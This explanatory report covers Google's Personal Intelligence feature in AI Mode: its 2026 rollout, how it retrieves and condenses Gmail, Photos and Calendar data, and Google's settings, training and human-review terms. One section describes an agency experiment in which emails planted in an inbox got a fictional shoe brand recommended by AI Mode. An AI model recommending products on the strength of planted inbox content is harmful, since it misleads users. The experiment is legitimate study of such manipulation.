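# Personal Intelligence in Google AI Mode and its use of Gmail, Photos and Calendar

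## What Personal Intelligence in AI Mode is and how it spread in 2026

Personal Intelligence is Google's name for features that let its AI use a person's data from other Google apps. It works in several Google products, including AI Mode, the conversational interface of Google Search. In AI Mode, an AI model writes an answer with links and takes follow-up questions. Someone who connects Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode can get answers that use a hotel booking, a receipt or an old holiday picture alongside pages from the web. Google brought the feature to AI Mode in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. Four months later, it announced an expansion to nearly 200 countries and territories, with no subscription required.

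Suppose a person asks AI Mode to suggest a new coat for an upcoming trip. With nothing connected, AI Mode has little information beyond the question, so the person can either accept a general list of coats or add that the trip is to Chicago in March and name some preferred brands. With Gmail connected, the short question may be enough. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes AI Mode taking the destination and timing from a flight confirmation in Gmail, considering the brands the person prefers, and suggesting windproof, versatile coats that suit Chicago in March.

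That example comes from a launch announcement, so it presents the feature at its best. But it illustrates how AI Mode can take facts from a person's mailbox that they would normally have to supply, including some they might not have thought to mention.

In a second example from the same post, a family wants things to do on a weekend away. AI Mode finds their hotel booking in Gmail and suggests an old-fashioned ice cream parlor because their Google Photos library has many ice cream selfies. AI Mode has to infer from the selfies that the family would enjoy the parlor, whereas a flight confirmation states the destination outright. An inference like this, a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what their data states, can be wrong in ways that a flight date usually can't.

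### AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app

Google's product names are easy to confuse. An AI Overview is an AI-written summary on an ordinary results page, while AI Mode lets people continue a search as a conversation. Google joined the two on 19 May 2026. A person can now go from an AI Overview to a follow-up question in AI Mode, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). People seem to use AI Mode differently from the old search box. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, as Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

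Google uses the name Gemini both for the family of AI models that AI Mode runs on and for a separate assistant, the Gemini app, which has its own settings and list of connected apps. Personal Intelligence appeared in the Gemini app first and later in AI Mode. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in line at a tire shop without knowing the tire size of the family minivan. The Gemini app suggested tires, including an all-weather set, mentioning family road trips it had found in Google Photos. It then read the van's license plate number from a photo and helped identify the exact trim from Gmail. Much of the writing about Personal Intelligence concerns the Gemini app and doesn't always apply to Search.

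Before 2026, Google's AI could already look things up in a user's mail, but the user had to name the app to search. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the design, explains that users of the Gemini app could tag @Gmail in a request to fetch flight details. The app could also tailor replies to past chats, but that personal material came from within a single product. With Personal Intelligence, the model picks the sources. In the paper's example, a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the trip, looks for past restaurant reservations as a guide to the user's taste, and combines what it finds with details such as the flight's arrival time and places the user has saved.

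### How this differs from older search personalization

Google had personalized Search for years before it introduced Personal Intelligence. The older personalization works mainly from a person's activity in Google's own services. Google's *How Search works with your activity* gives the example of someone who searches for chocolate cake, then starts typing "how to make" and may see a prediction about chocolate frosting. Other inputs include saved places, profile details such as age, gender and home address, and the general areas from which a person has searched.

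The effects of personalization are mostly modest. Google states that for most searches, people get the same results as anyone else who enters the same query from the same location. When personalization changes the results, it may reorder them or put videos above websites for someone who usually watches videos, according to another Google help page. A link at the bottom of the page lets the user see the results without personalization. Even with personalization off, Search still uses location, language, device type and current searches. It needs the user's location, for example, to give useful results for "pizza near me".

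Mail and photos include material from and about other people, unlike a search history, which records what someone chose to ask Google. A mailbox holds messages from people and companies, such as bills, bookings and school letters, and a photo library shows friends and relatives who made no decision about Search. Personal data can also shape the wording and content of an answer in AI Mode, whereas the same pages remain available further down when Google reorders a list of links.

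Ordinary search activity can also shape AI responses, according to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*, which gives the example of a tennis fan who gets an explanation of physics that uses tennis. A person who has connected neither Gmail nor Photos may therefore still receive a personalized AI answer. Declining Personal Intelligence keeps Gmail and Photos out of that answer but doesn't turn off this older personalization.

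### The rollout from January to May 2026

Google had announced its plans well in advance. Robby Stein, its vice president of product for Search, said on a podcast that the company had used I/O, its annual developer conference, to announce a future opt-in to "enhanced personalization", according to eWeek's *Google’s Future Search AI Gets Personal*. In December 2025, another Google executive, Nick Fox, still described personal context in AI Mode as a future feature.

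Personal Intelligence came first to the Gemini app, on 14 January 2026, as a test version for subscribers to Google's paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans in the United States. Woodward stressed that the connections are off by default. He also argued that Google has an advantage because the data is already on its servers, so users need not send it to another company. Fortune (2026) also described this advantage, reporting that all the leading AI labs are working on assistants with some knowledge of a user's preferences, but that few could match the data Google already holds. Woodward's point about where the data is stored is sound, but someone who has trusted Google with their email for years may still want to consider separately whether to let Search use it.

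Personal Intelligence followed in AI Mode on 22 January, according to Android Authority's *Google Search now knows what you did last summer* (2026). Google released the feature through Labs, its program for experiments, to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States who used Search in English. They could connect Gmail and Google Photos.

The subscription requirement for Americans lasted less than two months. On 17 March, Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) announced that the feature in AI Mode was open to users across the United States and was starting to roll out to free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome. In one of the post's examples, a person whose device has stopped working can get troubleshooting steps for the exact model without remembering what it is, because it is listed on the purchase receipt. In another, a traveler with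 a layover can get meal ideas that allow for the walk between gates.

On 6 May Stein announced that AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers outside the United States would also get the feature, as Jetstream Blog's *AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Goes Global* (2026) reported from Japan. Jetstream Blog listed Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Google Search as the apps to connect. It seems to have confused AI Mode with the Gemini app, which had launched with those four, since Google's own announcements for AI Mode that spring named only Gmail and Photos.

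The largest step came at I/O on 19 May, when Google announced that it was expanding Personal Intelligence in AI Mode to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, with no subscription. Most later statements that the feature is available "worldwide" come from that announcement. However, TechCabal's *Everything announced at the Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports that Google's page of subscription plans, updated the same day, still listed Personal Intelligence as a US-only feature of the AI Ultra plan. TechCabal advised readers in Nigeria to treat it as announced but not yet live, and to look in AI Mode for the option to connect the apps.

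Google's help page was also out of date. In April it still restricted the feature to subscribers, a month after Google had dropped that requirement in the United States. According to the same page, the connection to Google Photos isn't available in every region. The figure of nearly 200 countries therefore doesn't show which apps a person in Nigeria or Europe, for example, can connect. The best way to find out is still to look at the settings, as TechCabal advises.

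### Who can use it, and how many people do

Google's help page says users of Personal Intelligence must be at least 18 and signed in to a personal Google Account. The January and March announcements both exclude Workspace accounts for business, enterprise and education, so a teacher can connect a private Gmail account but not one managed by the school. The exclusion keeps most institutional mail out of reach, though some work material will still get in because people forward things to themselves.

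AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users by 19 May 2026, within about a year of its debut according to PPC Land (2026), and its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Google has not published usage figures for Personal Intelligence, including how many AI Mode users have connected Gmail, Photos or anything else.

The missing figure matters for policy because claims about how personalized answers affect society depend heavily on how many people have connected their apps. One billion people use AI Mode, where Google can offer to connect their apps, but the share who accepted could be anywhere from a few percent to a majority. The billion is an even poorer guide now that a person can move from an AI Overview into AI Mode by typing one follow-up question under an ordinary search. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app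 passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, but that count is for a different product and also includes people who haven't connected their apps.

### Calendar in July, Wallet in November

Personal Intelligence in AI Mode did not include Google Calendar at first, though many accounts describe it as if it had. In its 19 May announcement, Google named Gmail and Google Photos as apps that people could connect, "and soon Google Calendar". Engadget's *All the news you might have missed from Google I/O 2026* (2026) also described Calendar as on the way.

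Personal Intelligence in AI Mode gained access to Google Calendar in mid-July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Mode Now Pulls From Your Calendar* (2026) reported the connection on 15 July, citing a post by Stein on X, and Pal's *Personal Intelligence in Search now connects to Google Calendar* (2026) followed a day later. The connection began in the United States, and Stein promised more countries without giving a date. For its first six months, the feature had drawn on Gmail and Photos without direct access to calendars, though flight or dinner confirmations in Gmail could reveal much of the same schedule.

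Some of the confusion probably comes from Google's labels. The button in the settings was labeled "Google Workspace", the name for a family of apps that includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive. According to Google's help page in April, the connection would start with Gmail and later include others such as Calendar and Drive. Someone who read only the button could reasonably have assumed that Calendar was already connected.

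AI Mode only gets information from Gmail and Photos, but it can also add meetings to Calendar. It can take existing plans into account when someone asks about dinner tonight. Search Engine Journal noted that Calendar was the first announced Personal Intelligence connection that could create an entry. The same week, Google began letting US users link outside services to AI Mode. *Connect more of your apps to Search* (Mistry and Araújo, 2026) gives the examples of adding barbecue ingredients to an Instacart cart and asking Canva, a design service, for flyer templates.

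The most recent additions are connections to Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app, which Stein (2026) announced on 23 November 2026 in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*. Wallet began rolling out that day, and Google promised the other two for the following weeks, according to Newsroom America's summary of the post, *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). Schenck (2026) notes in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that Wallet had reached the Gemini app little more than a week earlier.

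These apps hold more sensitive material than holiday photos. With Wallet connected, AI Mode can read a person's spending information to suggest savings or the best credit card for a purchase. Google says it can't move, manage or invest the money. With Drive connected, it could work from documents, spreadsheets and PDFs. Google's example is a preparation plan for tax season, which suggests that these files may include financial records. The Gemini app connection is meant to let a person explore an idea in one product and continue in the other.

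Google also announced that AI Overviews and AI Mode would make more use of recent searches. It said a "Personalization" icon would soon appear below tailored responses to show what context AI Mode had used. Users who spotted an outdated detail there could correct it in the conversation, for example by typing that they were no longer vegetarian.

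## How AI Mode turns mail, photos and calendar entries into an answer

Suppose someone who has connected Gmail, Google Photos and Calendar asks AI Mode for "restaurants near my hotel on my upcoming trip". The request doesn't name the hotel, the city or the dates. AI Mode has to find the booking in years of email, infer roughly what the person likes to eat, search the web for restaurants near the hotel, and recommend something that suits the person and the trip.

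Venkatachary's January 2026 paper about the Gemini app is the fullest public account of how Google does this, and it uses almost the same request as its example. Its diagram puts a "Personal Intelligence engine" between the user's apps and the Gemini model, and shows Search as a product that would soon use the same engine. AI Mode therefore probably works in broadly the same way, but Google has published much less about it, and its help pages cover the process in a few sentences.

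### Deciding whether the question is personal

Looking through someone's mail takes time, and most questions don't need it. According to Venkatachary, the system separates general questions, which get a faster answer, from personal ones, which need more processing. The restaurant request is easy to classify as personal because it includes the words "my hotel". A question such as "what's a good coffee machine?" is harder, because a past purchase might be useful or irrelevant. Google hasn't published the rule AI Mode uses to decide.

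AI Mode seems to check for personal information readily. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google’s AI Mode Checking For Personalized Information* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a writer typed "best quarterback ever" and then "best baseball team", and both times AI Mode displayed the notice "Checking for personalized info". The writer hadn't connected Gmail or Photos, so any personal information must have come from activity in Google's own services. When the writer reran the baseball question without personalization, the opening paragraph was nearly identical, and the main change was that a table replaced a list in paragraphs. But after the same writer had researched a particular brand, AI Mode put that brand at the top of an answer about its industry.

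Google may want this first decision to matter less over time. Venkatachary describes the goal as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction". That would make personal data a routine input even when the question isn't personal.

### Splitting the request into several searches

AI Mode usually divides a question into subtopics and searches for each one at the same time, across several data sources. Google calls this technique query fan-out and explains it on its help page for AI Mode. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google Search, described the same process on a company podcast, Search Engine Journal reports. After the searches, the system combines the results into one answer.

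Fan-out began as a way to search the web and Google's other public data. With the January 2026 launch, it could also draw on a user's inbox and photo library, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google brings its Personal Intelligence personalization technology to AI Mode* (2026). For the restaurant request, the smaller searches might look like this:

- hotel bookings in Gmail for a date in the future
- flight confirmations, for the arrival time
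- old restaurant reservations and receipts
- photos of meals from earlier trips
- Calendar entries during the trip
- restaurants near the hotel, from the web and Maps

This list is an illustration, since Google doesn't show users the queries that AI Mode generates from their mail. AI Mode can run the first five searches together, but the last one has to wait for the address from the first. If AI Mode picks the wrong booking, it will search the wrong neighborhood and find restaurants that are real and open but no use to the traveler.

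Venkatachary writes that the model runs its personal searches "agentically". In AI research, that word usually means that a model uses the result of each step to choose the next, as this request requires.

### Searching the mailbox

A language model can't open a mailbox by itself, so it uses tool calls. It writes a short structured request, for example to search Gmail for hotel bookings after today's date, and ordinary software runs the search and returns the text it finds. The model reads that text and can then make another call. In Google's design, the Personal Intelligence engine handles this retrieval with the user's permission.

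Some questions need only one lookup. When Woodward asked the Gemini app for a license plate number at the tire shop, the answer was in one photo. Woodward distinguishes this kind of retrieval from reasoning across several sources, which the app needed to recommend all-weather tires based on old road trips. The restaurant request calls for both, because the hotel's name is in one email but the traveler's taste in food has to be inferred from many.

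The software also has to find the right email when its wording doesn't match the question. A hotel confirmation might read "We look forward to welcoming you to Alder House" and never use the word "hotel", so a search for that exact word would miss it. Venkatachary names dense retrieval as one of the methods behind the engine, along with Gemini Embeddings, a Google model that supports it. The paper doesn't explain dense retrieval, which is a standard method.

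An embedding model turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model until texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. To search, the software turns the query into a vector too and returns the items whose vectors are closest to it, using closeness as a proxy for relevance.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The invented ones below have two, which is enough to show the arithmetic.

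| Text | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Where am I staying on my trip?" | (0.8, 0.6) | |
| Confirmation for next month's hotel | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Receipt from last year's hotel | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Electricity bill | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

To compare the query with next month's confirmation, the software multiplies the first numbers together, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96. All the vectors here have a length of 1, so the highest possible score is 1, which occurs when two vectors point in the same direction. The electricity bill scores 0, so the software discards it.

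The two hotels are almost tied, though, because an old booking and a new one mean nearly the same thing. A search by meaning can't reliably tell them apart, so either a search filter or the model reading the emails has to account for the date. Google hasn't explained how its engine does this, and Venkatachary lists confusion about timing among the known problems.

Dense retrieval can also work for pictures. Some embedding models place images and text in the same space, so a photo of a bowl of ramen sits near the word "ramen" even without a caption. Google hasn't said publicly whether Personal Intelligence compares pictures this way or relies on labels and descriptions. The Gemini app's earlier connection to Photos could find pictures by saved faces and relationships, by place or date, and by a description of their contents, according to 9to5Google's *How the Gemini app’s new Google Photos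 integration will work* (2025). A search for dinners in Lisbon with a sister could use all three.

### Fitting a mailbox into the context window

Google doesn't give the model the whole mailbox because of the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Gemini 3, the model behind the January launch, had a window of one million tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. According to Venkatachary, a person's emails and photos alone often exceed that limit "by orders of magnitude".

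In an invented example, a person has 60,000 emails averaging 500 tokens each. That is 30 million tokens, enough to fill the window 30 times. Adding 70,000 photos at 1,000 tokens each brings the total to 100 million tokens, or 100 windows. If a search retrieves only the 40 emails that look most relevant, they take up 20,000 tokens, or 2% of one window, which leaves plenty of room for web pages and the conversation so far.

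Google calls this selecting and condensing "context packing". Venkatachary describes it as a way to "identify and synthesize appropriate pieces of information" for the model's working memory. Larger context windows haven't yet made it unnecessary. Gemini 4 Neon, which reached AI Mode in December 2026, still has a window of one million tokens, according to *谷歌搜索引擎接入Gemini 4 Neon，AI Mode可手动切换模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

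AI Mode can give a wrong answer because it didn't select a relevant email, and this is harder to notice than a misread email. In the invented example, the 59,960 emails it leaves out have no effect on the answer. If one of them is the hotel's notice that it has moved the guests to another building, AI Mode will recommend restaurants near the old address, and the wording of the answer may not reveal the mistake.

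The condensing can lose things too. For AI Mode, Google says that "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from relevant emails, photos and files may help to answer a question. When an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may simply be the email itself. A long hotel confirmation might shrink to a name, an address and two dates. That is enough to find restaurants nearby, but if the room rate includes dinner and the summary leaves this out, AI Mode may suggest somewhere to eat on an evening when the traveler has already paid for a meal. (These summaries also matter for what Google stores and trains on, a subject for the next section.)

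Open-ended questions depend even more on what the engine selects. Google's launch post for AI Mode suggested asking the system to "describe my perfect day", or to name the movie of one's life. No single email holds the answer to either, so the engine has to select a sample of the person's habits, and a different sample could produce a quite different answer. Users also can't check the answer against a booking, so it would be unwise to read much into it.

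### Combining personal details with the web

AI Mode now has the hotel's address and some clues about the user's taste, and it searches the web for restaurants. Google's ranking systems retrieve relevant, recent pages from its index, and the model bases its answer on those pages and links to them. Google calls this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It makes the model less reliant on its training data, which may be years out of date for restaurants.

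The model then writes the recommendations. It might put a seafood restaurant first because the traveler has booked several like it, and leave out one that closes before the flight lands. According to Google, AI Mode may show a set of web links instead if the system doesn't have enough confidence in the quality of an AI answer.

An experiment by an American search marketing agency suggests that web results often fail to act as a check on the personal material. In *Your Inbox Might Be the Next AI Search Signal*, Sussman, Tandoh and Dombrowski (2026) describe setting up a new Google account, connecting it to Personal Intelligence and sending it short emails that recommended products. Some of the brands were fictional, including a running shoe called Velstride. These appeared in 35.7% of AI Mode's answers to relevant questions, although no web page could support them. Real brands that the agency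 planted by email appeared in 55.8%.

The count covers every appearance of a brand, so it may include answers that only mentioned the email. Still, a single message in the inbox was often enough to bring a product that doesn't exist into a list of recommendations. In the restaurant example, a friend's old email praising a bistro might lead AI Mode to recommend it even though it has since closed. The fictional brands never came with a web citation, so a careful reader could treat a missing citation as a warning sign.

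### What each app contributes

Gmail is the strongest source of plain facts because bookings and receipts contain names, addresses, dates and prices, usually in an automatically generated, standard format. For the restaurant request, Gmail supplies the hotel and probably the flight. Old reservations also suggest the traveler's taste and budget, though a receipt doesn't show whether they enjoyed what they paid for.

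Photos is better for places, people and habits. A photo library might show that the traveler usually eats outdoors, or that two small children come along on most trips. AI Mode has to infer these things from pictures the person took for other reasons. A photo can sometimes also supply a fact. In *The Power of Personal Intelligence in Gemini and AI Mode*, Gabe describes asking for LED signs similar to the last one bought. AI Mode recommended some and displayed Gabe's photo of the earlier sign, with a link to it in Google Photos.

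The marketing agency's experiment also compared the two apps. Brands that it planted by email, real and fictional combined, appeared in 53.6% of answers, compared with 10.5% for brands that it planted in Google Photos. Sussman and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because the emails connected a brand to a reason for choosing it, while a picture of a product doesn't show whether its owner likes it. The experiment didn't test how useful Photos is for recognizing places or family members. The photos had a clear effect only for coffee machines. The brand there was Jura, which is already well known, so AI Mode may have needed little extra evidence to recommend it.

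Calendar provides times and commitments. If the traveler has concert tickets for 7:30 on the second evening, AI Mode can suggest an early dinner near the hall, or suggest nothing for that evening. Search Engine Journal points out that this kind of personalization is different because it depends on timing, not interests. The same person could ask the same question on Tuesday and Wednesday and get different answers. Calendar entries can also help AI Mode determine which of two hotel bookings is current, if the person keeps the calendar up to date.

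Google says past searches and other activity in Search and Maps can also shape the answer. If the traveler looked up ramen bars in the city last week, that may influence the list as much as any email.

### What the user sees

AI Mode displays "Checking Connected Apps" and "Applying Personal Intelligence" while it works, according to 9to5Google's *AI Mode rolling out Personal Intelligence to make Google Search ‘uniquely yours’*. In the finished answer, small Gmail and Photos icons appear next to text that draws on those apps, much like citations for web pages. The user can tap an icon to see the source and then open the email or photo, as PPC Land reports from Gabe's examples.

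The icons are most useful for checking facts. The traveler can tap the one beside the hotel's name to see whether AI Mode has found the right booking. The icons help less with inferences. If AI Mode writes "since you enjoy seafood" and the icon leads to one receipt from a fish restaurant, the traveler can see the source but not what else AI Mode checked or why it relied so heavily on that receipt.

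At the end of a personalized answer, the user can choose "Try without personalization" to run the question again. This is of little use for the restaurant request, because it would remove the hotel along with all other personal data. It works better for questions that make sense without that data, such as which coat to buy. Even then, a different second answer doesn't prove that personal data caused the change, because AI models often vary their wording between runs and may pick different examples. A third run would help show how much of the difference is chance.

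The Gemini app has similar features with different labels. Woodward says that the app "will try to reference or explain" the information it used, and that users can ask for more detail when it doesn't. They can also regenerate an answer without personalization or open a temporary chat that leaves out personal data.

### Speed against depth

Each additional search makes an answer slower, and people expect a search engine to be quick. To answer the restaurant request quickly, AI Mode might stop once it has found the hotel and a few well-reviewed places nearby. With more time, it could also compare old reservations, check the calendar and read reviews for mentions of a children's menu. Venkatachary describes balancing delay and quality as a continuing problem. In the Gemini app, a notice such as "Personalizing" appears during longer processing, and people who use the "Thinking" or "Pro" models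 can press "Answer now" to cut it short.

When someone searches with Ask Photos in Google Photos, quick results appear first, and these are usually enough for a word like "beach". Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* explains that Gemini models keep working in the background to narrow down the results for a question such as "What did I eat on my trip to Barcelona?"

The balance depends partly on the model. At launch, AI Mode sent the most complex queries to Gemini 3 Pro and simpler ones to smaller models, SiliconANGLE reported. Users could also pick "Fast" or "Pro" from a menu. Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default on 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaced it for all users in November.

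Google designed Hydrogen, a Gemini 4 model, for quick everyday tasks. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* that paying subscribers have also been able to select Gemini 4 Neon since early December. Google recommends Neon for questions that need several steps of reasoning, a description that fits the restaurant request fairly well. A stronger model would probably be better at telling two bookings apart. But Google hasn't said whether the choice of model changes how much of a person's mail AI Mode searches, or only how well it reasons about what it finds.

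### What Google has documented, and what it hasn't

The table below sets the public information on the two products side by side.

| Part of the process | Gemini app | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | The model runs several personal searches for one request | Google describes query fan-out on its help page |
| Searching mail and photos | Tool calls and dense retrieval, according to Venkatachary | Google says that models may look at emails and photos and then summarize them |
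| Context packing | Venkatachary describes it in outline | Google hasn't described it for AI Mode specifically |
| Google apps that users can connect | Workspace (including Gmail, Calendar and Drive), Photos, YouTube and Search services, with Wallet since November 2026 | Gmail and Photos, with Calendar since July 2026 and Wallet since November |
| Quick exit from a slow answer | "Answer now" | A choice of faster or slower models |

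AI Mode probably relies on context packing too, since Venkatachary's diagram shows it and the Gemini app using the same engine. The two products may still differ in ways that affect answers. For example, AI Mode has to combine personal details with Google's web rankings on nearly every question, while someone might use the Gemini app for hours without needing a web page.

The most important missing information is about accuracy. Google acknowledged in both January announcements that Personal Intelligence makes mistakes, and referred to its own testing, but gave no figures. Venkatachary's paper describes types of error in some detail, but not how often they occur. For the restaurant request alone, it would help to know how often AI Mode chooses the right booking when there are several, how often it misses an email that would have changed the answer, and how often people prefer the personalized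 list to the ordinary one, all of which Google is well placed to measure.

Google also hasn't disclosed how many emails or photos a typical answer draws on, or how it weighs a personal detail against a web page that contradicts it. The January paper is almost a year old, and AI Mode has changed its default model at least twice since then, so even a figure from the launch might no longer apply. Outsiders can study only the answers. Sussman and colleagues acknowledge that they could count how often a planted brand appeared across 1,922 responses but had no access to the retrieval process that put it there.

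## Connecting and disconnecting the apps, and what Google keeps

AI Mode can read a person's mail or photos only after they have turned on several settings in their Google Account, Gmail and Google Photos. Google changed some of these settings in 2026 and is gradually moving accounts to the new versions, so two people may see different menus. The steps below follow the menus that reporters described in October and November.

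The terms that apply to these settings are harder to find in one place. In July, Google's help center listed separate articles on connecting content apps, search history, saved media and personalized recommendations. The April 2026 version of the article on connecting content apps has the most detailed terms for mail and photos. Its eligibility rules predate the worldwide rollout, but its terms on training and human review still seem to apply. *AI Mode Personal Intelligence* (Chen, 2026) found much the same terms in Google's help pages on 23 November, though its publisher labels the article as AI-assisted.

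### The settings that must already be on

AI Mode can't use Gmail or Photos unless Google is saving the person's search activity. Google is replacing the old setting for this, Web & App Activity, which covers many Google products, with Search Services History for Search services. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the saved record can include searches, AI Mode's answers, uploaded images, places viewed in Maps, travel booked through Flights and Hotels, and "data from apps you connect to Search services". If two people share a device, one person's history may contain the other's searches.

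Search also needs permission to personalize, which is given through a setting called Personalized Recommendations, formerly Search Personalization. This setting lets Search services tailor results, news feeds and AI answers to the person's profile and saved activity.

Many people will find both settings already on, because Google based them on each person's earlier choices. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that someone who let Google save their activity but had turned off personalization, for example, now has the history on and the recommendations off. Tom's Guide's *Google wants to train its AI on your search history* describes the history as on by default for everyone who hadn't turned off Web & App Activity. That fairly describes the effect, since these people didn't have to make a new choice.

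Personal Intelligence only works with search history on, so a person can't have AI Mode look up a hotel booking without letting Google save their search activity, including the question and the answer. They can delete the record afterward.

Gmail has its own control as well. Google offers two "smart features" settings for the content of Workspace apps. One allows sharing within Workspace, for instance to show a flight from Gmail in Calendar. The other allows products outside Workspace, such as Maps and Wallet, to use the content too, and this is the one that matters for Search. To turn it on from a computer:

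1. In Gmail, open Settings and then "See all settings".
2. On the General tab, find "Google Workspace smart features" and open its settings.
3. Turn on "Smart features in other Google products" and save.

The Gemini app also needs this setting to connect to Workspace, so turning it off should block new access to Gmail from both products. This is useful for someone who can't remember what they have connected.

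Google Photos needs its own setup. For the Gemini app, Google requires people to turn on Face Groups, which groups pictures by the faces in them, and to select their own face. They must also let Photos estimate missing locations. Google's help page for Search also refers to setup steps in Photos. These steps make personal answers more useful, because the software can't distinguish a user's family holiday from a friend's without identifying the user's face. Connecting Photos can therefore give Google new information as well as access to old pictures.

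### Connecting Workspace and Photos

With those settings on, the route to the connection itself is:

1. Open the Google Account page and choose "Data & privacy".
2. Choose "Personalization settings".
3. Choose "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services".
4. Under "Additional Personal Intelligence", choose "Connected Content Apps".
5. Press "Connect" next to Google Workspace, Google Photos, or both.

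*Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026) described this route in October for people who wanted to disconnect, and users can connect the apps on the same page. On 9 November, HelenTech's *Gmail や Google フォトのデータを広告に使われないよう、検索のパーソナルインテリジェンスとの連携を解除する設定方法* showed matching menus in Japan. According to Newsroom America, Google's announcement two weeks later gave a shorter version, in which users open Search Personalization and then Connected Apps. AI Mode may also display an invitation to connect, so users don't have to look for the menu but can more easily agree without seeing the other settings.

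Workspace and Photos have separate buttons, so a person can connect one without the other. The menus that reporters describe have no option to share only part of an app's contents, such as a folder of travel bookings or a single photo album.

### What the connection permits

According to Google's help page, pressing "Connect" allows all Search services, not only AI Mode, to access the connected apps. These services include Discover, Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. The menu lets people choose which apps to share, but not which Search services may use them. Google's published examples mostly concern AI Mode, and it hasn't explained what Translate, for instance, might do with Gmail data.

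Anyone who used the Workspace button to connect in April, when only Gmail was available, also agreed to connect apps added later, such as Calendar and Drive.

It isn't clear whether Google asks again each time it adds an app. The November announcement describes Drive as an app that users will choose to connect, which suggests a new decision, but the April wording suggests that the old permission might be enough. Anyone who wants to share Gmail but not Drive may want to recheck the list of connected apps once Drive becomes available, because Drive may hold contracts, tax returns and medical letters that they didn't consider when they decided to share their email.

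### Training on summaries, excerpts and inferences

In its January launch post, Google wrote that AI Mode "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". It added that training uses limited information, such as prompts and the model's responses. Many readers would take this to mean that the text of their emails isn't used for training.

According to the help page, Google trains its generative AI models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that AI Mode uses to answer personal questions, including any short email that serves as its own "summary". It also trains them on the questions, the answers, and information about how the models produced those answers.

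The two statements are compatible only because of the word "directly". Google trains on what AI Mode takes from the inbox to answer questions, not on the whole inbox. What it takes can include complete emails. How much mail this exposes depends on how often someone asks personal questions, and asking several a day could gradually expose much of their important mail.

Even the launch post's narrower description covers personal data. If AI Mode writes that a restaurant is a short walk from the hotel where the user is staying in March, the response contains the main facts of the booking. Google was more explicit about the Gemini app that same month. In the paper on its design, Venkatachary listed as training material summaries, excerpts and inferences, alongside prompts and responses.

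Before using the data for training, Google disconnects it from the person's account and uses automatic filters to remove identifying or sensitive details. It keeps the training data for up to four years, according to its page on Search Services History. Google doesn't publish how often the filters miss something, so outsiders can't judge how well they protect people's data.

Google offers no separate setting that keeps the personal answers but stops the training. The help page includes a question from a user who wants this, and Google replies that people can still use AI Mode without connecting their apps. It also asks people not to connect apps containing "personal or confidential information" that they wouldn't want Google to use for training. Most mailboxes contain such information, so a cautious reader who followed this advice literally would not connect Gmail.

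### Human review

Google also uses human reviewers, including staff of outside service providers, to find faults, check safety and improve answers. A reviewer might judge whether an answer was inaccurate or harmful and write a better one for the model to learn from. Reviewers can see a subset of the questions and answers, along with the summaries, excerpts and inferences from mail and files, and a short email may appear in full.

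Google hasn't said how large the subset is. AI Mode has a billion monthly users, so the chance that a reviewer reads any particular answer is probably small. But users can't find out whether a reviewer has read one of theirs, and some emails are private enough that even a small chance is too much.

Photos have somewhat stronger protection. Reviewers may see summaries and inferences based on a photo library, and images that AI has generated from it, but not the original photos, except in cases of abuse or harm or when the user sends feedback. Pressing "thumbs down" on a bad answer about a family photo may let a reviewer see the photo, so it is safer to correct the mistake with a follow-up question.

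Google says it disconnects personalized interactions from the user's account and reduces the personal information in them before outside service providers see them, unless it is investigating abuse or harm. It doesn't specify whether the same limits apply to its own employees.

### One booking email, from inbox to training data

Suppose a traveler has booked a room at Alder House, an invented hotel. The long confirmation email in Gmail contains the traveler's name, the hotel's address, the dates 3 to 6 March, the last four digits of a payment card, and a request for a ground-floor room because of a recent knee operation.

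Connecting Gmail doesn't by itself make the traveler's hotel confirmation email training material. That changes when the traveler asks AI Mode for restaurants near the hotel. AI Mode finds the email and might condense it to "Alder House, 3–6 March, ground-floor room". The summary might also mention the knee operation, which could help AI Mode avoid restaurants with stairs. AI Mode then uses the summary and web pages to write its answer.

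Google now has the booking in two places. The original email is still in Gmail. The question and answer, possibly with other data from the email, are in Search Services History, where Google's rules for Search apply.

Google may select this material for training or review, after disconnecting it from the traveler's account and running its filters. The card digits were probably never in the summary, and the filters may well catch the name. The hotel and the dates could easily remain, since the answer makes little sense without them. A stranger would learn almost nothing from these details, but a colleague who knew about the trip might recognize the traveler.

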